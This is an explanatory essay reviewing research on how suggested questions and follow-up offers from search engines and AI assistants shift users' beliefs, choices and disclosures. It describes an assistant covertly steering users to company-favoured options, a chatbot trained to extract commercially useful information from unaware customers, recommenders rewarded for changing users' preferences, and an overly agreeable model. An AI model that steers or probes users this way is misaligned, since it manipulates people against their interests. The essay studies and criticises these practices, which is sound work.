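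Leung and Urminsky call a query such as "caffeine health risks" directionally narrow because it leans towards one answer. They first examined queries that 768 people wrote unprompted on six topics. Between 9 and 34 per cent of the queries leaned one way, depending on the topic, and people tended to lean towards what they already believed. The tendency was weak, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. It was stronger (0.34) when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, although only 8 per cent of them said they wanted to confirm what they thought.

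Most people's own queries were thus fairly neutral, so a one-sided suggestion will often be more slanted than the question it replaces, even for users who have an opinion.

The researchers then randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards the two groups' average opinions differed in the direction of their queries on all six topics. The gap ranged from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. A standard deviation measures how much opinions vary from person to person, and psychologists usually call a gap of 0.8 large. For caffeine, a third group searched for both benefits and risks. On a seven-point scale, the average opinion was 5.06 after the query about benefits, 4.43 after the balanced one and 3.51 after the query about risks.

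In a follow-up test, Leung and Urminsky assigned 251 people to the three caffeine queries but secretly showed everyone the results for the balanced one. The groups' opinions did not measurably differ, which indicates that the effect comes mainly from the search results rather than the wording of the query. Similarly, positive suggestions in Epstein's experiment added nothing to the effect of the results. Leung and Urminsky's test, with about 84 people per group, could have missed a small effect of the wording, but not one as large as the effect of the search results.

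People probably react differently when they see "arrested" suggested after a neighbour's name. That suggestion sounds like a fact, whereas people learn little from "caffeine health risks" because they already know that caffeine may have some.

Search results also affected people's choices. In a laboratory in the Netherlands, 346 students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then picked an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52 per cent took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36 per cent of those who had read about risks. The stakes were low, but a single assigned query changed what about one in six students took home.

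Effects may be smaller when people research a question of their own. In another study, 674 people named a food or drink they were unsure about and wrote a query. The search engine secretly replaced each query with one about benefits or one about risks. Opinions averaged 4.30 in the benefits group and 3.62 in the risks group. The paper reports this gap as 1.97 standard deviations, but its test statistic implies about 0.35, so 1.97 is probably a misprint.

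### One-sided questions to an assistant

A sentence of balance at the end of an assistant's answer does not cancel the effect of a one-sided question. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people replies from a 2023 version of ChatGPT to one-sided queries. The replies acknowledged the opposing view. The one on caffeine's benefits, for example, warned that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. Opinions still moved in the direction of the query, by about half a standard deviation for petrol prices, crime and nuclear energy. (The figure for caffeine, 0.1, is too small to fit the reported significance and may be another misprint.)

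More thoroughly balanced answers do change what people believe. The researchers built two chatbots on ChatGPT and asked 793 people to research how age affects mental abilities using one of them. One chatbot gave the most relevant answer to each query, and the other covered several perspectives at about the same length. People who used the second came away with a more favourable view of ageing (3.98 compared with 3.40) and found the answers just as useful and relevant. The same was true for search engines that mixed in results for a balanced query.

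Leung and Urminsky describe this as belief updating. The studies show that people take in the additional information, which is encouraging because they could have dismissed whatever contradicted their views. The studies don't show that people's opinions became more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that on a topic where one side is simply wrong, broader results could expose some people to errors they would not otherwise have seen.

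Getting users to correct for a narrow query themselves worked less well. A second search did not weaken the link between people's earlier and later opinions, though that test had only 130 participants. Asking people to imagine the opposite query before they searched reduced the gap between the caffeine groups from 1.67 to 0.87 points. This suggests that showing an opposing question next to a one-sided one would help somewhat, even if nobody clicked it. But many users will glance at a list of suggestions without thinking that hard about it.

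Whether an assistant agrees with a user can depend on how the user phrases a message as well as on its subject. In *Ask Don't Tell*, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested language models with 440 prompt variations. The models agreed less when users phrased a view as a question than when they stated it as a claim, and agreed more when users sounded more certain. Having a model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced agreement more than instructing it not to flatter the user.

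This evidence suggests that "Is this medicine doing me more harm than good?" is a better suggestion than "I think this medicine is doing me more harm than good." Most suggested questions already have the safer form, but a system that drafts the user's whole message could produce either. The experiment measured how models reply but did not measure what readers then believe. Questions can also contain assumptions. An assistant asked "Why is this medicine so hard to stop?" may accept that it is hard to stop.

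### People who already have an opinion

Leung and Urminsky mostly chose topics people can easily change their minds about, and they expect smaller effects where people hold strong views. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search on Debated Topics* (2024), a study of longer searches by Wang and Liu, supports this. They had 1,321 people make three searches each on a contested issue and varied how biased the results were. Attitude change did not differ significantly between the levels of bias.

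The study could have missed a small effect of biased results on such people, but a sample of this size should have revealed an effect as large as the one among Epstein's Americans, who had barely heard of the candidates. The Indian voters, who knew their candidates, also shifted their views far less than the Americans did. Suggestions therefore seem to influence users most when they are new to a subject, such as the patient with a new prescription or someone looking up a local candidate for the first time.

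Wang and Liu also found that most of the attitude change happened during the first of the three searches. If that holds for assistants, the first question in a conversation may influence beliefs more than the follow-ups do, although a follow-up that introduces a new subject could act like a first question.

### Suggestions that prompt scrutiny

Suggestions can also encourage people to question what they read. In 2018, Yamamoto and Yamamoto tested what they call query priming, in which a search engine's autocomplete and related searches include queries meant to stimulate critical thinking. Someone looking up a food supplement, for example, might see queries about its side effects or the evidence for it. People who saw these suggestions entered more queries, returned to the results page more often and were more likely to visit pages that offered evidence.

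These changes in how people search do not necessarily change their opinions. But because people's beliefs depend on the pages they read, getting them to open better pages is a promising start.

In *Suggestive Answers Strategy in Human-Chatbot Interaction* (2024), Yamamoto tested something closer to follow-up offers. In the study, 300 people used chatbots to make decisions. Some of the chatbots ended their answers with a hint that there was another side to the matter, without explaining it. People who got these hints asked more questions, took longer to decide and considered more perspectives in their final decisions.

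The hint worked by leaving out the opposing view. A complete answer could have included it, as the broader chatbot in Leung and Urminsky's study did, and saved the user a question. Users who ask for the other side may think harder about it than those who merely read it, but users who don't ask never learn what it was. For the patient, an answer that states a risk of combining the medicine with alcohol is better than one that ends by hinting at it.

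### Completing an opinion and proposing a question

Experiments on AI writing assistants show that text suggestions can change opinions even when they don't lead people to new pages. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues had more than 2,500 people write about political and social questions. Some used an assistant that suggested the next words and always favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, these participants' opinions had moved towards that side. Most did not notice the bias, and warning people about it did not prevent the shift. The shift was larger than when people read similar suggestions as ordinary text.

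This result does not apply directly to suggested questions. A writing assistant's suggestion contains the persuasive claim itself. Someone who accepts the words "because tests treat every pupil the same" has made that argument under their own name, and people tend to bring their opinions into line with what they have said. Clicking "Do tests treat every pupil the same?" commits the user to no view, and the answer may be no. Most of the persuasion in that case is in the answer, which is why Leung and Urminsky found no measurable effect of the query once everyone saw the same results.

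Some suggested messages state a feeling and a reason on the user's behalf, such as "I'm worried about the side effects, so what else could I take?" A user who sends this has described themselves as worried, and may come to feel that way. Under ByteDance's guidelines, human evaluators should reject suggestions that presume to know the user's feelings or opinions, including this one. No one appears to have tested whether such messages change what users believe.

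### How large and how lasting the effect is

Reading one-sided material after a one-sided query can shift the belief of someone without a firm opinion by roughly half a standard deviation, compared with a balanced query. In Leung and Urminsky's caffeine study, the difference was 0.45 standard deviations for the query about benefits and 0.60 for the one about risks. But they assigned everyone a query, and real users ignore most suggestions. If 25 of 100 people click a one-sided question that replaces a balanced one, and each of them shifts by half a standard deviation, the average opinion of all 100 moves by only an eighth of a standard deviation. A survey of a few hundred users could easily miss that change. Still, the shift may matter a great deal to some of the 25, and an assistant with hundreds of millions of users would affect very many people.

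This calculation probably overstates the effect of a typical suggestion, because most are less one-sided than "nuclear energy is bad". It also doesn't account for a series of suggestions that all lean the same way. Epstein's poster suggests that repeated exposure increases the effect, but by less each time, at least when the bias comes from the content people read.

How long the effect lasts is much less certain. Epstein's participants, like Leung and Urminsky's, stated their opinions right after searching. Later conversations, other sources and forgetting could weaken the effect. But it could persist if the new belief leads to a decision people seldom revisit, such as stopping a medicine.

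## How assistants propose the next question, and for whose benefit

An assistant may follow an explanation of a blood pressure medicine's side effects with "Shall I list some natural alternatives?" It hardly matters whom such offers serve if people rarely accept them. The best evidence on how often people accept them comes from users who gave researchers their chat histories.

### How often ChatGPT users follow a proposal

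*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 300 people in the United States and four European countries. The participants used their right under the European Union's data protection law to request a copy of their data from OpenAI, then donated it for a few dollars. They donated about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, containing 825,000 turns, each made up of a user message and the reply to it. The analysis covers about 756,000 of these turns because it leaves out the first and last months, when few participants were active. The participants wrote most of their messages without expecting researchers to read them, so they had little reason to behave differently from usual. The study only accepted regular users, with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

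The researchers had the language model GPT-4o compare each ChatGPT reply with the user's next message and decide whether the reply ended with a proposal and whether the user followed it. They counted a conversation as "followed" if the user followed at least one proposal, and as "not followed" if it contained proposals but the user declined or ignored them all.

| Outcome | Share of turns | Share of conversations |
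|---|---|---|
| User followed a proposal | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| User did not follow a proposal | 24.6% | 30.2% |
| ChatGPT made no proposal | 57.1% | 39.7% |

Users followed the proposal in about 43 per cent of the turns that contained one (18.3 out of 42.9). In OPPO's test of conversation starters, users clicked on only 1.61 per cent of displays. But OPPO counted everyone who saw the starters, while Karnam and colleagues could count only people who wrote another message, because someone who reads a proposal and leaves gives no reply to label. In a conversation of six turns, the average in the collection, the user replies to five of ChatGPT's messages and leaves after the sixth. If the sixth contains a proposal as often as the others, take-up drops to about 36 per cent. It would drop further if the study had included people who asked one question and left.

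The figure also combines requests for information with offers, because Karnam and colleagues' definition of "steering" covers both. If ChatGPT asks "Which version of Windows do you have?" and the user types "11", the user has followed a proposal, but the exchange only helps with the user's original question, whereas accepting "Shall I list some natural alternatives?" changes the subject. The study doesn't count the two separately, so the share of turns in which ChatGPT changed what people asked could be well below 18.3 per cent.

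The labels are also rough. On a sample of 262 turns, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 75 per cent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other about 90 per cent of the time, so GPT-4o was clearly worse at the task. The 90 per cent figure is an estimate from the reported Cohen's kappa of 0.83, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, about 42 per cent given how common each label is in the table. Karnam and colleagues conclude that people find such labelling almost as hard as GPT-4o does, but they compare this kappa directly with GPT-4o's accuracy, which includes chance agreement.

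How much this matters depends on which labels GPT-4o mixed up. If it mislabelled one in ten turns without a proposal as turns with a proposal that the user followed, those errors would make up about a third of the 18.3 per cent.

### What changed after GPT-4o

Karnam and colleagues report that the share of conversations in which users followed at least one proposal rose from about 11 per cent to almost 50 per cent after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The graph's label refers to turns, but the text refers to conversations, so I would trust the direction of the change more than its size.

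ChatGPT users also weren't randomly assigned to the old or new model, and much else changed at the same time. The share of conversations about programming was 52 per cent lower on GPT-4o than on the older GPT-3.5, while the share about health was 33 per cent higher and the share involving role-play was nearly three times as high. In role-play, the assistant tends to end its messages by asking what the player does next, so any player who answers is following a proposal.

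The length of conversations matters too. If *p* is the chance that a user follows a proposal in any one turn, the chance of at least one followed proposal in *m* turns is

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

With *p* at 18.3 per cent, this comes to 33 per cent for two turns, 70 per cent for six and 87 per cent for ten. The formula treats turns as independent, which they aren't, but it shows that longer conversations will more often count as "followed" even if ChatGPT's behaviour doesn't change. However, conversations would have had to become about six times as long for length alone to explain a rise from 11 to 50 per cent. Probably ChatGPT also started making more proposals, or users became more willing to follow them.

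Karnam and colleagues found that conversations were longer when users followed a proposal, and concluded that successful steering fosters longer exchanges. The same arithmetic weakens this claim, because a long conversation has more chances to contain a followed proposal. Someone with a complicated problem will also talk for longer and have more use for an offer of help. A fairer comparison would count only the messages after a proposal. Ideally, ChatGPT would withhold the proposal from some users at random.

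### Companions, assistants and advisors

GPT-4o also labelled how people used ChatGPT: as an assistant for tasks such as drafting emails, as an advisor (most often on health or money), or as a companion for chat or role-play.

| Role | Conversations with a followed proposal | Conversations with only unfollowed proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Companion | 42.3% | not reported |
| Assistant | 34.4% | 30.1% |
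| Advisor | 25.3% | 55.6% |

About 81 per cent of advisor conversations contained a proposal, compared with 65 per cent of assistant conversations. When there was a proposal, users followed one in fewer than a third of advisor conversations but more than half of assistant conversations. This is mildly reassuring, because people who ask for advice about their health or savings seem to pursue their own questions more than others do. However, the roles were hard to tell apart, and GPT-4o's labels for them were only 72 per cent accurate.

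The figure for companion conversations is probably high largely because 43.3 per cent of them are role-play. Another 24.3 per cent are about mental health. Following ChatGPT's lead matters much more in those conversations than in role-play, but the study doesn't give a separate figure for them.

Participants disclosed personal data in about 60 per cent of conversations where they followed a proposal, compared with about 40 per cent of those where proposals were made but none were followed. Part of this gap comes from the definition of following a proposal, since a patient who answers "Do you take any other medicines?" follows a proposal and discloses health information in the same sentence.

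### Questions that improve the answer

That disclosure may be what the patient needs. An assistant that knows about the other medicines can warn of an interaction, and the patient may not have thought to mention them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which language models did well on written medical cases but much worse when laypeople acted out the same cases. The laypeople had trouble supplying the details that mattered.

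Sayres and colleagues at Google trained a health assistant to ask for such details. They had 130 Americans discuss a health question of their own with it and with an ordinary version of Gemini, in random order and without knowing which was which. The new assistant asked a clarifying question in 88 per cent of its first replies, compared with 8 per cent for ordinary Gemini.

Participants found the new assistant more helpful, better tailored to their situation and better at understanding their goals. They also talked to it for longer when they wanted to know what was causing a symptom, averaging 5.0 turns compared with 3.3 for Gemini. For other questions, such as how a diet works, the conversations were no longer than with Gemini. This makes sense, because explaining a cough depends more on the patient's history than explaining a diet does.

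However, participants had no clear preference between the two assistants for a future topic. The new assistant also showed its answers in a separate column, so its questions may not account for all of its advantage. The study measured what people thought of the conversations, not whether they got better information or made better decisions.

Smaller interview studies by the same team show that where an assistant places a question affects whether people answer it. In the first, eight of ten participants preferred an assistant that asked questions for four turns before answering anything, which suggests that people will accept a delay if they can see what the questions are for. In the second, the assistant gave long answers with questions in the middle or at the end, and only one in ten participants answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical.

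### Less checking after a clarifying question

Answering an assistant's questions can also make people less careful with its reply. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York. Half answered two clarifying questions first, and the other half got a recommendation straight away.

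Each participant made three decisions, and two of the three recommendations broke a requirement listed on the screen. In the lock example, the assistant could ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves. It then recommended a lock suited to self-installation that would take two weeks to arrive, although the user needed it within a week.

| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
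| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Some of this extra acceptance is reasonable. Recommendations made after questions reflected people's answers, while recommendations made without questions followed randomly chosen preferences. People who had answered questions therefore had less reason to ask for something else, and fewer of them did.

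But the errors had nothing to do with preferences. After clarifying questions, participants accepted 60 per cent of the recommendations whose error concerned something the assistant had asked about. When the error concerned something else, they accepted 43 per cent, close to the 39 per cent among people who got no questions. Apparently, once people had discussed the installation, they treated it as settled.

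Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether the change occurred because the assistant asked questions or because its recommendation visibly followed the user's wishes. In practice the two nearly always go together. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people might check more carefully before spending their own money. Participants did not report more trust in the assistant after it asked questions, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed the change.

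### How the choice of questions can decide the outcome

In these studies, the assistant asked questions to fit its answer to the user. A company may also care which answer the user ends up with. Banchio, Liu and Perlroth study this case mathematically in *Controlling the Conversation* (2026). They work at Bocconi University, Stanford and Reddit, and developed much of the paper while at Google Research.

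In their model, an assistant helps a user choose one of *n* options. Option *i* is worth *v<sub>i</sub>* to the user and *π<sub>i</sub>* to the company. The company knows what each option is worth to it, but at the start neither side knows what the options are worth to the user. Each question divides the remaining options into groups. The user learns the average value of each group and picks the group with the highest average. The process repeats until one option is left.

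Suppose there are five restaurants, with these invented values:

| Restaurant | Value to the user | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 5 |
| E | 2 | 5 |

If the assistant asks "Would you like A, or something else?", the user takes A, the best choice. If it asks "Would you like B, or something else?", the user compares B's value of 6 with the other four options' average of 4.75 and takes B. The user never learns about A, and the company earns five times as much as it would have from A. The two questions sound equally helpful, and neither contains a false statement.

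The company can't lead the user to an option worse than the average of all the options, because at every step the user picks a group whose average is at least as high as that of the options it came from. In the example, the overall average is 5, so the company can lead the user to B but not to C, D or E.

It also doesn't know in advance that B is the one that will work. If it always proposes the same restaurant first, it will fail with every user who dislikes that one. Banchio and colleagues show that the company does best, in terms of what it can guarantee, by proposing single options in random order. They measure this guarantee as

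$$\gamma=\min_{v}\frac{\mathrm{E}[\pi]}{\pi^*(v)}$$

where E[*π*] is what the company earns on average and *π*\*(*v*) is what it would earn if it knew the user's tastes. The minimum is taken over all possible tastes, so *γ* describes the least favourable user.

In the example, the company should choose its first proposal at random from B, C, D and E, with equal probability. The least favourable user would accept only one of these four, only if it was proposed first, and would otherwise end up at A. The company then has a one in four chance of earning 5 and otherwise earns 1, so it makes 2 on average, or 40 per cent of the 5 it could have made. If A were worth nothing to the company, this guaranteed share would fall to 25 per cent. The guaranteed share is always at least 1/(*n* − 1).

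Users in the model are more passive than real users. They can't say "somewhere quiet near the station", and they never suspect that a better restaurant might be hidden under "something else". Banchio and colleagues call the paper a theoretical exercise and make no claims about practical use. It contains no data from real users, so it can't show that any assistant behaves this way.

The model is more useful for showing what protects users. If they can see roughly what the assistant has left out and get it elsewhere, the company gains nothing by hiding options. But the company does best by showing only the option that pays it most if users trust the assistant's account of what is available and stay whatever it shows them. About a third of the assistant sessions in Iannelli and Ai's browsing data included no visit to an outside page or search engine, which is more worrying given this result.

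In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio also argues that a fully predictable algorithm is fragile and that this bears on calls for transparency. But in the model, predictability hurts only the company's earnings, and users lose nothing by knowing what the assistant will propose. The guarantee also holds for the least favourable tastes even when the probabilities are fixed in advance, so a company could publish those probabilities and still draw the order at random.

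The paper mostly describes the company's separate aim in benign terms, such as safety, fairness or exposure to varied sources. Banchio's article also mentions advertising and prolonging conversations. The same mathematics applies to all of these aims.

### When an advertiser pays

Perplexity, an AI search engine, began testing sponsored follow-up questions in the United States in November 2024. Advertisers paid for a question to appear with an answer, and Perplexity's system wrote the reply to that question. The company later moved away from advertising. Amazon, Google and OpenAI have also put advertising in their assistants, though not always as questions.

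An advertiser can gain from a suggested question without influencing the answer. If a supplement maker pays for "Which supplements support healthy blood pressure?", even an accurate answer keeps a patient on the subject of supplements. A "sponsored" label shows users that someone paid for the question, but not which question they would have seen otherwise. Users can learn even less about an ordinary suggestion.

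No published experiment seems to have measured how sponsored questions affect users. The closest evidence concerns sponsored recommendations. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose a book to receive, using either a search engine or a conversational assistant. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. With the search engine, 22.4 per cent of people chose a sponsored book, slightly more than the 20 per cent expected if the promotion had no effect. With the assistant, 61.2 per cent did, and the vast majority didn't notice that it was promoting anything.

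Sponsored questions probably have a smaller effect than an assistant that argues for a book, because a single suggested question offers fewer ways to persuade. A free book is also a low-stakes choice. But the result suggests people are much less alert to promotion in a conversation than one might hope.

Users can also mistake ordinary suggestions for advertisements, as some did with app suggestions in ChatGPT. OpenAI then turned those suggestions off, admitted that it "fell short" and hinted at controls over which suggestions people see, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT*. A suggestion that a company considers useful can look identical to one that somebody has paid for.

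Businesses that run a chatbot on their own website can promote their products without buying a sponsored question, because they write the chatbot's instructions. They can tell it to end its answers with an offer to explain the prices. A visitor who asks whether a program works on an old laptop might read "Would you like to compare our plans?" This serves the seller, but most people expect a shop's website to sell them something. They have less reason to expect it from a general assistant they also ask about their health.

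### Chatbots that draw out information

A company can also gain from the user's reply. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a customer service chatbot that collects information for its owner while it answers questions. In the paper's main example, a customer of a commodity exchange asks why iron ore prices are still rising. The chatbot replies that prices have been volatile, remarks that the customer seems to follow the market, and asks about inventory levels. The customer mentions a serious backlog and slow consumption. The exchange could use such replies to refine its pricing models.

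A small language model decides at each turn whether the chatbot should ask the customer for the information or just answer. It was trained first on 600 invented conversations and then on simulated customers. It received a large reward for obtaining the information and lost points if the customer refused or ignored the question. It also earned points for holding back after a refusal, but received a heavy penalty for staying passive too long.

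Training on timing worked in simulated conversations. With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, the chatbot obtained the information in 87 per cent of them, compared with 86 per cent for the best of the existing methods that the researchers adapted for comparison. However, customers rejected or ignored half of that method's questions and only a quarter of the new chatbot's. The simulated customers were also more satisfied with the new chatbot. It responded to 98.7 per cent of their own questions, slightly less than the 99.7 per cent for an ordinary chatbot.

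Huang and colleagues also present the drop in average conversation length, from 3.1 turns to 1.9, as a benefit. But the test ended each conversation as soon as the chatbot had the information its owner wanted, so the drop mainly shows how quickly the chatbot got it. The simulated customers always had that information. Only six real people tried the system, and they were playing customers.

Of all the systems described so far, this one comes closest to manipulation. Its questions serve the company, and it works better the more they blend into ordinary conversation. The customer isn't told what the question is for, and might answer differently if they knew the exchange would use the reply to set prices. The system rewards a question for what it adds to the company's knowledge, whereas the reward in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* is based on what a question adds to the user's answer.

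Huang and colleagues condemn the use of such technology to collect private data or sensitive corporate information, and call for models that refuse to do so. That would exclude the worst uses, but it is hard to decide what a model should refuse. For example, a customer who describes a backlog may well be talking about their employer's warehouse, which could be sensitive information.

They also found that the chatbot did worse when the information had little to do with the customer's question. To fix this, they propose that future systems gradually steer the conversation towards a suitable topic before asking. The customer would then follow several harmless-looking questions meant only to prepare for the last one.

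### What OpenAI has changed

Most of the public record on the offers that general assistants make at the end of a reply comes from OpenAI, which has moved both toward and away from them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o more proactive and "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". OpenAI withdrew the update four days later because the model had become too agreeable. It did not cite the way the model guided conversations as a reason.

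In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, then ChatGPT's model for everyday use, to reduce what the company called "teaser-style phrasing" at the end of responses. Its examples included "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…".

Some of these phrases are worse than others. "If you want, I can turn this into a table" offers something many users don't need, so it makes sense to ask first. "I can tell you three things that most patients get wrong about this medicine" has the same drawback as the hints in Yamamoto's chatbots, because users who don't ask never get the information. It also adds messages without leaving anyone better informed than a complete answer would.

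OpenAI hasn't explained how the teasers arose. They may have come from training on users' preferences or signs of engagement, as Baidu's repetitive suggestions did, but this is a guess.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it said the model "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions". In TechRadar's *OpenAI finally fixed the most annoying thing about ChatGPT*, a reviewer reported noticing on the first day that the model no longer habitually ended its replies this way. One person's impression is weak evidence, and OpenAI has not published how often its models made offers before and after these changes, or how it decides which follow-up questions are unnecessary. A question about the patient's other medicines and an offer to write a poem about blood pressure both lengthen the conversation, and a model that simply asks less would lose the useful question along with the unnecessary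 offer.

The analysis by Karnam and colleagues ends in October 2025, before the 2026 changes, so its figures describe an earlier ChatGPT. Today's users may see fewer proposals. A second round of data donations could show whether they do, and whether the remaining proposals are the ones people need.

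## How to test whether an assistant steers its users improperly

To test whether suggestions steer people improperly, one first has to settle what would make them improper.

### Four criteria for manipulation

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that notions of manipulation depend on incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its score during training. It has intent if its behaviour looks planned to achieve an objective rather than accidental. Influence is covert to the extent that people don't know how the system is trying to change them, and harmful if they would have been better off without it.

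Suppose the company behind an assistant earns a commission on food supplements and trains its suggestions on both clicks and sales. After explaining a blood pressure medicine, the assistant suggests one question about alcohol and another about supplements.

| Criterion | "Can I drink alcohol while taking it?" | "Which supplements could replace this medicine?" |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Clicks raise the score | Clicks and supplement sales raise the score |
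| Intent | The question appears equally often whatever the commission | The question appears more often when the commission is higher |
| Covertness | The patient doesn't know why it appears, but would probably accept the reason | The patient doesn't know about the commission and would probably object |
| Harm | It may prevent a risky combination | It may lead the patient to stop a medicine they need |

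Incentive alone doesn't distinguish the two suggestions, because both raise the score. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a system may never learn to do what its training rewards, and that it could manipulate someone by chance. Intent is harder to establish because researchers disagree about how to measure it in an AI system. The table uses a change in the suggestions when the payoff changes as one possible sign of intent. Only the company could check this, by retraining the system with a different commission.

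Covertness is difficult to measure by asking users, because the question "Did the assistant try to influence you?" may prompt them to say yes. To assess harm, a tester must judge what is good for the user, and even accurate information can be used to harm them. Carroll and colleagues note that someone who wants to keep a traveller off a plane can talk about real recent crashes.

Under one definition of manipulation, a tester has to show that the assistant's steering serves an aim other than the user's, and that it works in a way the user doesn't notice or wouldn't accept. The tester doesn't have to prove intent. Intent matters for assigning blame, but a patient steered toward a supplement by a suggested question loses just as much if the model produced the question by accident. The harm determines how urgent the problem is.

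### Why a test doesn't need a neutral list

One objection to testing for improper steering is that no list of suggestions is neutral. Three questions about side effects favour that topic, a list meant to be balanced reflects its author's idea of balance, and offering no suggestions favours people who already know what to ask. If every design steers people, it seems arbitrary to call one improper.

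A test for improper steering only needs something to compare the suggestions with. For a social media feed, Carroll and colleagues consider several comparisons, including random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's feed and no platform at all. The comparison is easier for suggested questions, because a company can remove them and keep the rest of the assistant. The first standard is therefore what users would ask without suggestions. The second is what they would endorse on reflection, if they knew why a suggestion appeared and what else the assistant could have suggested.

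These two standards often conflict. A patient may never think to ask about alcohol but will probably be glad of the suggestion. Someone who types only "caffeine health risks" may welcome a question about benefits, even though it leads away from what they would have asked. Endorsement is the better guide in both cases, since limiting suggestions to what users would have asked unprompted would rule out much of the help that suggestions give.

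Users' endorsement fails as a test when the suggestions have produced it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. The system loses 100 points when it first shows him one, because he dislikes it, but gains 100 points for each further one once he is a believer. A system that maximises Bob's total approval, scored by what he wants at each moment, will therefore convert him whenever it can plan more than two steps ahead.

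Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if he had started out believing conspiracy theories, the system would keep showing them to him, even if he might otherwise have changed his mind. The 2024 paper compares eight such standards, and each one either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be practical. Under the most cautious standards, doing nothing is often the only acceptable action, which for an assistant would mean never mentioning alcohol.

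The numbers in Bob's example could be the same for someone who comes to enjoy a worthwhile subject they once found dull, so they can't be used to judge whether a change is good. A sensible compromise is to use unprompted questions to measure how much steering occurs, and users' endorsement to judge whether it is acceptable. Testers should ask users whether they endorse the steering both before and after it happens. If patients say beforehand that they don't want an assistant to suggest replacing their medicine, but approve after a month of such suggestions, testers should look more closely, because either good information or one-sided questions could have changed the patients' minds.

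In the 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues suggest a similar test for social media. A platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. They add that platforms have a conflict of interest over some of the answers, which is a reason to have outsiders ask the questions.

### How training can reward changing the user

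An assistant can come to suggest the supplement question without anyone at the company wanting it to. The company presumably wants to show people questions that interest them, and clicks are a proxy for that interest. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, describe a recommender system whose developers score it on how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can raise its score by getting better at predicting or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict, but the developers want only the first. This gap between the goal people intend and the goal they measure is a standard problem in AI alignment, and Krueger and colleagues list search results and automated suggestions among the systems it could affect.

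Suppose calm patients click on 5 per cent of the lists of suggested questions they see, and worried patients click on 20 per cent. If 100 calm patients each see ten lists, they click 50 times in total. Now suppose the first list includes an alarming question that worries 20 of them. The first list still gets its usual 5 clicks, but over the remaining nine lists the 20 worried patients click about 36 times, as do the other 80 patients combined. The total rises to 77, although the system is no better at finding out what patients want to know.

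Whether training teaches a system to change users so that they click more depends partly on how far into the future the reward extends. ByteDance's training for Cici scores one list of suggestions at a time, so the system isn't rewarded for causing a worry that leads to clicks a week later. But the training for Cici's conversation starters also rewards how much the user is likely to talk afterwards, which gives that system a slightly stronger incentive to change the user.

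Krueger and colleagues found that an extra round of selection can bring back a hidden incentive. In a simulated news service, they trained 20 recommenders in parallel and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. Each still learned only from its immediate results, but users' interests shifted faster and further than with ordinary training. A company that tries several versions of its suggestions for weeks and keeps the one with the most clicks selects in a similar way. The simulation doesn't show how strong the effect would be in real people, because the researchers built it so that seeing a topic always increased interest in it.

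In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied how recommender systems change what people want. They scored the choices each recommender led simulated users to make in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender trained for | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes after random recommendations |
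|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement scored highest on engagement (the first column), but its choices scored slightly below zero when judged by the users' original tastes. It had moved people towards tastes that made their behaviour more predictable.

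The penalty largely prevented this, but the good scores in the last row are partly circular because Carroll and colleagues trained that system on the same measures. They call the loss of engagement slight, although 5.28 is about 30 per cent below 7.49. It is only 8 per cent below the score of the system trained for immediate engagement, which is probably the fairer comparison for today's suggestions. The researchers also designed the simulation so that long-term training would reveal the problem, and they caution that real settings may differ.

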